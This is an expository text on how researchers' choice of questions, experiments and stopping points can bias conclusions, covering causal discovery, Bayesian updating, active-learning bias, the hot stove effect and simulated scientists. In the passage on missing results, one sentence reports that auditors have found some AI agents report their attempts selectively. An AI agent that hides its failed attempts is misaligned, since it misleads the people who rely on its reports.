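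If the hidden item is the correct setting of n on-off switches, asking about complete settings takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 questions, while asking about one switch at a time takes n. With 30 switches, the first method can take more than a billion questions and the second takes 30. At 1,000 experiments a day, the rate at which Adam could start them, the billion questions would take about 2,900 years. Some problems don't allow questions about one part at a time, however. A combination lock opens only when every digit is right, so nobody can test its digits separately.

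The number of questions needed also depends on what information comes with the answer. Suppose the learner proposes a set of items and gets a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. If the learner proposes only sets that might be correct, such as {7}, the reply may be "No, item 7 isn't in it," and the learner may again need 1,023 questions. But if the learner proposes the empty set, which can't be correct, the only possible counterexample is the hidden item, so one question is enough.

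This is a special case of a method that Angluin calls majority vote. The learner proposes the set of items that belong to more than half of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample rules out at least half of the candidates, so a learner that starts with N candidates needs at most about log₂ N questions. The proposed set may not itself be a candidate, so a learner that asks only about candidates may need far more questions.

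### Observations, experiments and causes

When the aim is to find causes, some truths stay out of reach however much a researcher observes. Suppose people who exercise more also sleep better. Exercise (X) may improve sleep (Y), or good sleep may give people the energy to exercise. Any pattern of association between the two fits both explanations, because probability theory allows

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

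In the middle expression, chance sets the level of exercise, and sleep depends on exercise. In the last, chance sets the quality of sleep, and exercise depends on sleep. Both give exactly the same data, so without further assumptions, observation can't identify the direction of causation, however many people we survey.

Researchers can test whether exercise affects sleep by assigning people to exercise at random. If those people sleep better than the rest, exercise affects sleep. If they don't, sleep may affect exercise or the two may have no direct link. The experiment can't show which, because random assignment removes any influence that sleep normally has on exercise.

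With more variables, observation reveals some causal directions. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated among cars in general, but both stop a car from starting. Among cars that won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. This pattern shows that the battery and the tank are causes of the failure, not effects of it. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) lists all 25 ways in which three variables can affect one another without feedback. Observation sorts these into 11 groups but can't separate the members of a group. The largest group has six members, one for each order in which three variables can influence one another when every pair is directly linked.

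They then ask how many experiments it takes to work out the whole structure. In each experiment, the researcher randomises at most one variable and records all the others. Suppose that Z affects X and Y, and that Y affects X:

1. Randomising X shows that X affects neither Y nor Z. The recorded values also show that Y and Z have a direct link, but not its direction.
2. Randomising Y shows that Y affects X but not Z, so the link between Y and Z must run from Z to Y. X and Z also turn out to have a direct link, and since X doesn't affect Z, Z must affect X.

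Two experiments were enough for three variables. For N > 2 variables, N − 1 experiments are always enough, so eight variables take at most seven. For ten genes, each with a high, medium or low level of activity, nine experiments are enough, whereas testing each pair while holding all the other genes constant could take at least 295,245.

In the worst case, any method that randomises one variable at a time needs at least N − 1 experiments. Whatever order the researcher chooses, each variable may turn out to affect none of those not yet randomised. After N − 2 such experiments, two variables remain, and the researcher knows that they are directly linked but not which affects the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case, although it may in easier ones.

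A researcher who can randomise several variables at once, independently of one another, needs far fewer experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that the number is log₂ N + 1, with log₂ N rounded down. For eight variables, this makes four:

1. Randomise variables 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. Randomise variables 1, 2, 5 and 6.
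3. Randomise variables 1, 3, 5 and 7.
4. Randomise nothing and observe.

For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one and leaves the other alone, and so tests whether the randomised one affects the other. The last experiment shows which pairs have a direct link. It is necessary because the first three all randomise variable 1 and so can't reveal what affects it. If the researcher can randomise only two of the eight variables at a time, the number of experiments rises to five.

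These counts depend on strong assumptions:

- No unmeasured factor affects two or more of the variables.
- No variable affects itself through a loop of causes.
- The way the researcher picked the sample doesn't create false associations.
- Separate effects never cancel exactly. A drug might raise blood pressure directly and lower it by the same amount through weight loss, and would then seem to have no effect.
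- The researcher can randomise every variable and has enough data to detect every association without error.

Dropping some of these assumptions requires few extra experiments. In *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) consider systems that may have unmeasured common causes, feedback and effects that cancel, but in which every effect is linear, meaning that doubling a cause doubles its contribution. For every pair of variables, the researcher then needs one experiment that randomises the first and not the second, and another that does the reverse. With N variables, the minimum number of experiments is the smallest K for which there are at least N ways to choose ⌊K/2⌋ things from K. Eight variables require five experiments, because there are only six ways to choose two things from four but ten ways to choose two from five.

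| Variables | One randomised at a time | Any number at once | Any number at once, allowing hidden causes and feedback but only linear effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 13 |

The last column requires at most three more experiments than the column before it. Those extra experiments seem worth running to avoid assuming that the researcher has measured every common cause, although assuming linear effects may be just as risky. Many laboratories also can't randomise hundreds of variables at once.

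### Whether limit results matter for finite research

One objection to Gold's approach is that real research stops at some point. A learner who guessed at random for the first million answers and then adopted a good strategy would still identify the truth in the limit. A proof that a strategy succeeds in the limit therefore does not show how good the learner's guess will be after 100 answers, or after any other number fixed in advance.

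Researchers took such problems seriously. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, explains that Gold's model was popular until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced another, and that the limitations of the first help to explain the design of the second. In Valiant's model, the learner draws a finite number of random labelled examples and must then give an answer that is probably approximately correct. Formally,

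P(error < ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the error is the chance that the answer is wrong about a new random example, and the learner chooses how small to make ε and δ.

This model gives definite sample sizes, but it also accepts answers that leave out something important. In the search for one item among 1,024, a learner who names the wrong item is mistaken about only two items, the one it named and the hidden one. If all items are equally likely to come up, its answer is right 99.8% of the time, even though it hasn't found the hidden item. Likewise, in Cang's task, an equation that was right everywhere except at the peak would be wrong on 7% of the range and would pass if ε were 10%.

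Impossibility proofs apply more directly to finite research, because if no strategy can identify the truth with unlimited time and error-free data, none can with limited time or noisy data. In *A Universal Method of Scientific Inquiry*, Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1992) describe a learner who receives basic facts about an unknown structure, such as which of two objects comes first, and must settle on a true hypothesis that goes beyond those facts. They construct a method that solves every problem of this kind that any method can solve, so if it fails on a problem, the learner can be sure that no other method would solve it. For example, the method works if the learner knows that the objects form a line with a first member, a last member or both, but no method can guarantee success if the line has neither. Osherson and colleagues add that such results are interesting only to the extent that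 the model resembles real inquiry.

An impossibility proof shows only that no strategy succeeds for every truth in a given class, with a given kind of data. A learner who sees only positive examples can still identify the hidden set of numbers if told in advance that it is finite. A less demanding goal may also be achievable. *Language Generation in the Limit* proves that, for any list of candidate languages, an agent that sees only positive examples can eventually produce only new strings that belong to the true language, even when no learner could identify that language. An agent may therefore give only correct examples without knowing the rule behind them.

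The results on how many experiments are needed apply to finite research, but they assume perfect data. Eberhardt and colleagues describe theirs as the lowest of the worst-case bounds, a baseline for measuring practical strategies. Noisy data and small samples can only increase the number of experiments needed, while knowledge of the system can reduce it. If an agent reports all the causal relations among eight variables after three experiments, it had an easy case, relied on what it already knew or assumed, or guessed.

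## When choosing the questions distorts the conclusion: results from probability and statistics

The counts of experiments above assume results without error. Real results are noisy, so an experiment usually makes a hypothesis more or less probable without settling it. A simple result in probability theory appears to rule out a kind of self-deception that this uncertainty seems to allow, in which an agent convinces itself of a hypothesis it favours by repeatedly choosing questions whose answers are likely to support it.

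### Why an ideal reasoner can't steer its own beliefs

Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 30% chance that a compound is toxic. A test comes out positive for 80% of toxic compounds and 10% of harmless ones, so the chemist should expect a positive result with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A positive result would raise the probability that the compound is toxic to 0.24/0.31, or about 77%. A negative one would lower it to 0.06/0.69, or about 9%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, is

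0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 0.30,

which is where the chemist started.

The same is true of any hypothesis H and any question. P(a) P(H | a) is the probability that the answer is a and H is true. Exactly one answer comes back, so adding up these probabilities over all the possible answers gives the whole probability of H:

Σₐ P(a) P(H | a) = Σₐ P(H and a) = P(H).

Conservation of expected belief means that a Bayesian may expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction. A Bayesian here is anyone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who updates them on whatever they learn.

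A Bayesian can still choose whether a test is likely to raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis with a probability of 50% might be certain to pass a test if true and 90% likely to pass if false. It then has a 95% chance of passing, but a pass raises its probability only to 52.6%, while a failure lowers it to zero. The row of yeses in the 2-4-6 game misleads only a player who hasn't considered the true rule.

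Language models don't behave like Bayesians. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and scored how strongly it favoured an answer at each stage. He and colleagues then fitted the equation

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

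For a Bayesian, M should be zero, because the earlier belief can't predict the direction of the change. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, so models that leaned towards an answer tended to move further towards it. Random error in the scores would push M below zero, so such error doesn't explain the positive values.

In forecasting, a larger M was associated with lower accuracy, although leaning further could have improved accuracy if the first beliefs were underconfident. Setups with M around 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, M was never distinguishable from zero. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old. They also gathered no evidence as they reasoned, so the study doesn't show how an agent responds to its own experiments.

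A martingale is a sequence with no predictable drift. Beliefs that form a martingale eventually settle, though possibly on something false. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses this convergence to define a language model's final belief.

### What evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian should never turn down free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains the proof and describes several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

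Hosiasson imagined a photographer who is deciding whether to travel to a country town, where taking photographs is possible only in fine weather. Suppose that the trip earns £100 if the weather is fine and loses £80 if it rains, and that the chance of fine weather is 40%. Going would lose £8 on average, so the photographer should stay at home. Now suppose there is a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. The photographer can go if it predicts fine weather and stay at home if it predicts rain. This plan earns

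0.32 × £100 − 0.12 × £80 = £22.40

on average, where 0.32 is the chance of a correct forecast of fine weather and 0.12 is the chance of a false one.

Good's general proof compares choosing after the result with choosing before it. Let f(j, k) be the value of taking action j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is at least as good as the right because it lets the reasoner pick the best action for each result, instead of one action for all of them. The two sides are equal only if a single action would be best whatever the result, so that the evidence doesn't affect the choice. Good added that looking up one's own records is a kind of observation, so the theorem also supports using all the evidence one already has.

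The theorem is about what the photographer should expect, given their own probabilities. If the forecast is in fact always wrong, they will travel only when it rains and lose £80 each time.

Good's theorem doesn't help anyone choose between questions. For this, researchers often use expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer to a question is expected to reduce uncertainty. They measure uncertainty in bits:

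U = −Σₕ P(h) log₂ P(h),

where h runs over the hypotheses. If Uₐ is the uncertainty that remains after answer a, the expected information gain of question q is

EIG(q) = U − Σₐ P(a) Uₐ.

Someone searching for a number from 1 to 8 starts with three bits of uncertainty. Asking whether the number is in the upper half removes one bit. Asking "Is it 1?" removes about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, which rules out only one number.

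*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives several equivalent ways of writing this quantity. One is

EIG(q) = Σₕ Σₐ P(h) P(a | h) log₂ [P(a | h) / P(a)].

If every hypothesis gives an answer the same probability, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A question is therefore informative only to the extent that the hypotheses under consideration give its answer different probabilities.

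These results all depend on the reasoner's own probabilities. They also assume that the reasoner uses every answer and accounts for how the answers came about. Research often does not meet these conditions, and then the choice of questions can distort the conclusion.

### A truth outside the hypothesis space

Suppose an agent studies how a quantity y depends on a setting x, which can range from −1 to 1. The agent assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that each measurement contains some random error. The best way to pin down a line is to measure at its two ends, because errors in points that lie close together can tilt the line a long way. After n measurements, divided equally between the ends, the variance of the agent's estimate of the line's height at x is

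σ²(1 + x²)/n,

where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. This is largest at the ends and smallest at 0, so an agent that maximises expected information gain keeps going back to the ends.

Now suppose that the truth is y = x². At both ends, y is 1. Apart from random error, the agent sees a flat line and concludes that y is 1 everywhere, although y is 0 at x = 0. The data contain no sign of the mistake. Further measurements at the ends only make the agent more confident, and it has no reason to measure at x = 0, where it expects to learn least.

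An agent that measured at random points would have done better even if it had kept fitting a straight line. Its fit would have approached the best line, y = 1/3, whose average squared error across the range is 4/45. The line y = 1 has an average squared error of 8/15, six times as large. The random points would also clearly not have fallen on a straight line, which might have led the agent to question its assumption.

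Statisticians call it misspecification when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Updating can't correct it. A Bayesian who assumes a straight line gives every curve a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem with 1,000 simulated experiments. In each, a learner took 100 measurements of a quadratic curve, either at random or wherever the expected information gain was highest. When the learner's hypothesis space contained quadratic curves, both methods eventually predicted equally well, but maximising information reached that accuracy sooner. When the hypothesis space contained only straight lines, maximising information led to worse predictions than measuring at random. This difference tended to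 be larger when the best straight line was a poorer fit to the curve.

In these experiments, the most informative next measurement doesn't depend on the values observed so far. The learner could therefore list every measurement before making the first one, and a surprising result would not lead it to measure in a different part of the range.

It is a peculiarity of this kind of model that the answers don't affect the next question, so Sloman and colleagues also tried one in which they do. A simulated person chose whether to accept gambles, and the learner had to work out the person's preferences from choices among 200 gambles. If the person weighed the odds as classical decision theory prescribes, and the learner assumed this, choosing the most informative gambles worked well. If the person instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, but the learner still assumed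 classical decision theory, it made worse predictions than if it had asked about random gambles.

One remedy was to assume more noise. When the learner that fitted straight lines assumed random errors ten times their real size, the disadvantage of choosing informative measurements disappeared. Sloman and colleagues then repeated the test with the original measurement points and found almost the same improvement. The gain therefore came almost entirely from vaguer predictions, which their scoring method penalises less when they are wrong. The learner became less sure of its line but did not necessarily find a better one. A learner that assumes too much noise also needs more data to reach a firm conclusion. Sloman and colleagues' other suggestions include testing for misspecification and adding some exploratory measurements.

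Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show where the error comes from. Let f\* be the truth, f̄ the best candidate in the hypothesis space and f̂ the candidate that the learner settles on. The average squared error is then

E(f̂ − f\*)² = E(f̄ − f\*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)].

In the example above, f\* is x², f̄ is 1/3 and f̂ is 1. The first term, 4/45, is the error from considering only straight lines, and no choice of measurements can reduce it. The second, 20/45, is the error from measuring only at the ends. The third is zero here, but with other kinds of model it can be negative, which means the two errors partly cancel.

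Tang and colleagues turned this into a rule that favours measurements that are informative, resemble the conditions the learner cares about, and are likely to make the errors cancel. To find measurements that make the errors cancel, the method trains a second model to fit the existing data while disagreeing with the first, then takes measurements where the two models differ. They tested the rule on three simulated tasks with misspecified models: fitting a line to a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and deciding when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. The rule led to better predictions than choosing measurements at random or by expected information gain alone. In the last two tasks, it did so with the least representative measurements of any method, so spreading measurements evenly isn't the only protection.

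Another approach changes how the learner updates its beliefs. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual rule with one that relies less on the assumed model. The resulting method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

### Missing results

Evidence can also mislead when some of it never reaches the person who draws the conclusion. Suppose a researcher tests 20 hypotheses, all of them false, at the usual 5% level, which means that each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

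1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A researcher who reports only the successes will therefore have a "finding" almost two times out of three, even though no real effect exists. If all 20 results are on record, a reader can see that one success in 20 is what chance would produce.

A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can become overconfident in a result. Suppose the 20 tests all concern one hypothesis, each on fresh data, and the reader gives it a 50% chance of being true. Each test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A reader who hears of one positive result, and thinks there was only one test, will raise the probability to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. But over 20 tests, a true hypothesis is almost certain to produce at least one positive result, and a false one does so 64% of the time. A reader who knew that 20 tests had been run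 would raise the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.64), or 61%.

This breaks the conservation of expected belief. If the researcher stays silent when all the tests fail, the uninformed reader's belief stays at 50% in those cases and rises to 94% in all the others. The average belief rises to about 86%, though the hypothesis is true only half the time. The informed reader avoids this error by treating silence as evidence too, which lowers their belief almost to zero when the researcher reports nothing.

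Picking the best of several attempts has a similar effect on measurements. If an agent scores 20 equally good variants of a program with random error, the best score will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. Scoring the winner again on new data removes this bias. For yes-or-no findings, the researcher can demand stronger evidence from each test by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a 0.25% level, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. Both remedies require knowing how many attempts there were, and auditors have found that some AI agents report their attempts selectively.

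### Samples chosen for their interest

A researcher who reports every result can still reach a wrong conclusion by analysing the data as if they were selected at random. Suppose a program measures tumours in 100 scans, and an expert can check only some of them. The program is wrong by 1 mm on 90 ordinary scans and by 11 mm on 10 unusual ones, so its average error is 2 mm. An agent designed to learn from mistakes might send the expert an unusual scan half the time. The average error in the checked scans would then be about 6 mm, three times the true average.

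Choosing which items to have checked or labelled is known as active learning, and the resulting error is active-learning bias. The agent can correct it by giving less weight to the scans that it was more likely to choose. If it chose a scan with probability q from a pool of N, the weight is 1/(Nq). An ordinary scan has q = 0.5/90 and a weight of 1.8, while an unusual one has q = 0.5/10 and a weight of 0.2. The expected weighted error is

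0.5 × 1.8 × 1 mm + 0.5 × 0.2 × 11 mm = 2 mm,

which is correct.

This works for a single choice. Later choices are harder to weight because the agent doesn't check the same scan twice, so the pool shrinks and the probabilities change. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for this case. If the agent checks M items altogether and chose the m-th with probability qₘ, its weight is

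vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1].

If the agent chooses at random, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 if the agent checks the whole pool, because it has made no selection. An earlier version of the formula was also correct on average, but it gave more weight to items checked early, which made its estimates less stable.

The correction works only if every unchecked item has some chance of being chosen next. The agent that measured only at the ends of its line can't use it, because it has no measurements from the middle to weight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random a small fraction of the time. With that change and the right weights, the agent would approach the best straight line, but it would still not find the curve unless it noticed that the points in the middle didn't fit.

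When Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines to curved data, their weights improved predictions, bringing them close to the best possible even with few points. With neural networks that classify images, the weights again removed the bias from the estimates of error. But networks trained with the weights did no better than networks trained without them, and in several cases did slightly worse.

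This happened because two biases had opposite effects. A network with about 80,000 adjustable parameters can fit its training examples too closely, which makes its error on them smaller than its error on new ones. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes the error look larger. On one set of handwritten digits the two effects were similar in size, so correcting for the selection left nothing to offset the overfitting. The straight line had too few parameters to overfit much, so the same correction clearly helped. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights whenever the aim is to measure how well a finished model performs, because training is over by then.

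Of 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images that Farquhar and colleagues examined, only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. The physicist David MacKay had noted it in 1992 but argued that a Bayesian could ignore it. Under the likelihood principle, data affect conclusions only through how probable each hypothesis made them, and the reason for choosing one measurement over another doesn't change those probabilities.

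Farquhar and colleagues reply that the principle is controversial and that MacKay's argument assumes the truth is among the hypotheses being considered. The curve y = x² shows why this assumption matters. An agent that knows the relationship has the form y = cx² can learn that c is 1 by measuring only at the ends, and its predictions will then be right everywhere. The same measurements would mislead an agent that assumes a straight line.

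### Giving up after bad luck

An agent also chooses when to stop asking about something. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average reward is 0. The agent keeps trying the option until its average reward so far falls below 0, then never tries it again.

Half the time, the first payoff is −1 and the agent stops with an estimate of −1. One time in eight, it wins, loses and loses again, and stops with an estimate of −1/3. One time in 16 it stops after five tries with an estimate of −1/5. The sum continues:

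−(1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/16 × 1/5 + …) = 1 − π/2 ≈ −0.57.

Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, proves that if someone tosses a fair coin until heads first outnumber tails, the expected share of heads is π/4. If heads count as losses (−1) and tails as wins (+1), a share s of heads gives an average of 1 − 2s, so an agent that stops as soon as it is one loss behind has an average estimate of 1 − π/2, or about −0.57. Propp also reports that waiting for heads to lead by two gives an expected share of ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent that waits until it is two losses behind therefore has an average estimate of about −0.39, which is less biased but still below the true value of 0.

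Every agent that follows the original rule eventually stops trying the option, although about 8% are still trying it after 100 attempts. An agent stops only when its estimate is negative, so if a hundred agents compared their final estimates, they would all agree that the option loses money.

Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, hot or cold. They argue that caution and resistance to change, which people often attribute to temperament, can come from learning itself if the learner repeats what has worked and avoids what has failed. A risky option is more likely than a safe one to disappoint early, and a learner who then avoids it never sees the better results it might have given later.

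In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that a learner who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while one who underestimates it avoids it and leaves the error uncorrected. Denrell also shows that trying an option less often, without dropping it completely, is enough to create a bias.

The problem affects medical trials that assign more patients to the treatments that look promising. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under fairly general conditions, the average result for each treatment in such a trial tends to underestimate its true effect, and they propose a correction. This is compatible with the finding that the best of 20 scores is too high, even within one study. Each treatment's result is too low on average over all the ways the trial could have gone, but the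 treatment that happens to come out on top may still look better than it is.

Abandoning an option does the most harm when it was the best one. Mathematicians study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Suppose a safe option always pays 0 and a risky one pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The risky option is better, averaging 0.2. A greedy player, who always chooses the option with the higher average so far, starts with the risky one and switches if its average falls below zero. The probability of this is 0.4/0.6, so two players in three abandon the better option for good.

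*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains that such players never return to the other option because their estimate of it can't change while they aren't choosing it. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that, in the problems it studies, a greedy player is certain to settle permanently on one option, which may not be the best. Economists call this incomplete learning.

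A more careful player may also learn incompletely. Thompson sampling is a popular method in which the player draws a plausible value for each option at random from its current beliefs and tries the option with the highest draw. Suppose two options are identical and both always pay. After n₁ tries of one and n₂ of the other, the chance of choosing the first again is

(n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2),

according to *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021). Whichever option gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In the long run, any division of the tries is equally likely, so one time in five the player makes more than 90% of its tries on one of two identical options. This costs the player nothing in payoffs. But someone who read the log might take the neglected option for an inferior one.

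Incomplete learning can even be the best policy. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a player who plans perfectly, but values later payoffs less than earlier ones, may still settle on the worse option. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) explains that this depends on the discounting, and that without it the corresponding rule leads to complete learning. Good's theorem still holds, because it applies to free evidence, and here each try of a doubtful option uses up a try of a better-looking one. Similarly, a research agent with a limited budget may be right to drop a line of work after two failures, but its estimate of how promising the work was will still be poor.

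### Whether the plan matters once the data are in

Statisticians disagree about whether someone interpreting data needs to know when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. Is the coin biased towards heads?

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. They calculate a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the extreme results are those with nine or more heads, and the p-value is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the extreme results are those that take 12 or more tosses, and the p-value is 67/2,048, or 3.3%. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

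A Bayesian finds this absurd, because the researcher's intentions don't affect how the coin lands. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of the data is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The factors 220 and 55 don't depend on θ, so they cancel when the Bayesian compares hypotheses, and the conclusion is the same under both plans.

Frequentists reply that ignoring the plan lets researchers cheat. A researcher who tests a true null hypothesis at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false positive. With no limit on the data, a researcher who keeps checking is certain to find a false positive eventually. A Bayesian who can ignore the stopping rule might therefore seem able to reach any conclusion by waiting until the data support it.

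Conservation of expected belief prevents a Bayesian from guaranteeing support for a false hypothesis by collecting data until the evidence favors it. Suppose a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a 50% chance and collects data until it reaches 95%. If the Bayesian's probabilities are accurate, at least 95% of the hypotheses that reach this target are true, so at most one false hypothesis reaches it for every 19 true ones. Since true and false hypotheses were equally common at the start, at most one false hypothesis in 19, or about 5%, can ever reach the target, however long the Bayesian keeps collecting data.

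This protection is weaker for an investigator who starts out nearly convinced. If the initial probability is 90%, there are nine true hypotheses for every false one, and by the same calculation up to 47% of the false ones may reach 95%. An onlooker who accepts the statistical model but doubts the hypothesis can therefore see a substantial risk that the investigator will end up wrongly convinced, even though the investigator sees a risk of less than 5%. The onlooker is still protected if they update their beliefs from the data rather than from the investigator's conclusion.

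The protection also fails for some probabilities that Bayesians use in practice. To express ignorance about an average, they sometimes spread belief evenly over every number from minus infinity to infinity. This is not a genuine probability distribution, because any fixed amount of belief per unit of length adds up to infinity. With this starting point and normally distributed data, the probability that the average is above zero equals one minus the one-sided p-value. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 5% is certain to succeed eventually, even if the average is exactly zero. The same is therefore true of a Bayesian who keeps collecting data until the probability that the average is above zero exceeds 95%.

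The same dispute applies to the agent that drops an option after a loss. A frequentist objects that the agent's estimates are too low on average for an option whose true average payoff is 0. A Bayesian who began by thinking every chance of winning equally likely, and then saw a single loss, would estimate the average payoff at −1/3 with a great deal of uncertainty. If the chances of winning really are spread evenly across many options, that estimate is correct on average for the options that start with a loss.

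Bayesians ignore a stopping rule only if it depends on nothing beyond the data they have. If an agent stops because of a second dataset that it never reports, its decision to stop is evidence about that dataset, and a Bayesian needs to know the stopping rule as much as a frequentist does.

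## Computer simulations of scientists who choose experiments in different ways

Mathematics can show how one reasoner's choice of questions distorts a conclusion, but the calculations soon become unmanageable when many researchers choose experiments based on their theories, revise those theories and share their findings. Researchers therefore study such communities with agent-based simulations, programs in which many artificial scientists follow fixed rules. The programmer also creates the world these scientists investigate, and so can compare their theories with the truth, which is impossible in real science.

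In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used simulations to test famous advice about which experiment to run next. Karl Popper told scientists to try to falsify their theories, and Lakatos stressed crucial experiments, for which rival theories predict different results. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists mostly run experiments whose results they already expect. In all three cases, a theory guides the choice. The 2022 preprint reports three sets of simulations, and the 2026 journal version reports five.

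### An artificial world and its scientists

The simulated world is a set of points in a space with several dimensions. If the world represents an alien species, each point is an animal, and the dimensions might be height, weight and memory. The points form clusters, and within a cluster some dimensions may be correlated, as height and weight are.

In each experiment, an agent fixes the value of one dimension, and the program draws the other values at random from the animals that match. An agent might ask for an animal that weighs 40 kg and find out how tall it is and how well it remembers.

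An agent's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. The approximation is close only if the network has learned some regularity in the observations. If tall animals are always heavy, for example, one number can stand for both height and weight. The theory's error is the difference between the original observation and the rebuilt one. Agents adjust their theories after each new observation and may share observations or theories with one another.

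The agents differ in how they choose the next experiment. Agents with a non-random strategy start with ten random observations and then still choose at random 10% of the time. In the preprint's main set of 9,060 simulations, Dubova and colleagues also varied the number of agents, the complexity of the world and of the theories, how much agents could measure, and what they shared.

They scored each theory in two ways. Perceived success is how well it fits the data the agents collected. Actual success is how well it fits a representative sample of the whole world. The table gives each strategy's average error compared with that of agents that chose experiments at random, so a negative number means a smaller error.

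| Strategy | Where the agent looks next | Error on own data | Error on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Seek novelty | Far from all its earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Falsify | Near an observation its theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Resolve disagreement | Near an observation on which its theory and another agent's differ | −405 | +667 |
| Confirm | Near an observation its theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

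Agents that chose experiments at random built the theories that best described the world. Agents guided by a theory did worse, but their theories fitted their own data better, so they had good reason to think they were doing well. Two mixed strategies, one combining disagreement with confirmation and the other combining disagreement with falsification, showed the same pattern.

### Why success looked real from the inside

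Suppose the alien species has two equally common forms, A and B, and an agent's theory happens to describe A well. If the agent seeks confirmation, it will mostly ask about animals like A. Its occasional random choices will bring in some of the others, but only about 5% of its data will come from B. If the theory's average error is 1 on A and 9 on B, then its error on the agent's own data is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4,

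while its error on the whole species is 5. A random chooser sees both forms equally often and might settle on a theory with an error of 3 on each. Its error is then 3 on its own data and 3 on the species. Anyone who judged the two theories by the data behind them would prefer the first.

Agents that try to falsify their theories avoid this problem, but they keep running experiments similar to those where their theories failed, so their data may come from a few areas that their theories explain poorly. Agents that seek novelty collect varied but unrepresentative data, like someone who studies human height by looking for unusually tall and unusually short people.

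Overfitting does not seem to explain this result. If it did, groups that fitted their own data unusually well should have described the world unusually badly, but Dubova and colleagues found that they tended to describe it better (a rank correlation of 0.35). Some of that correlation may come from differences between the simulated worlds, since a complicated world makes it harder both to fit the data and to describe the world. Still, a better fit went with a worse description of the world only when Dubova and colleagues compared one strategy with another. An agent's fit to its own data may therefore be a fair guide to its progress, but a bad way to judge whether it or a rival with a different strategy is closer to the truth.

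### How far the result holds

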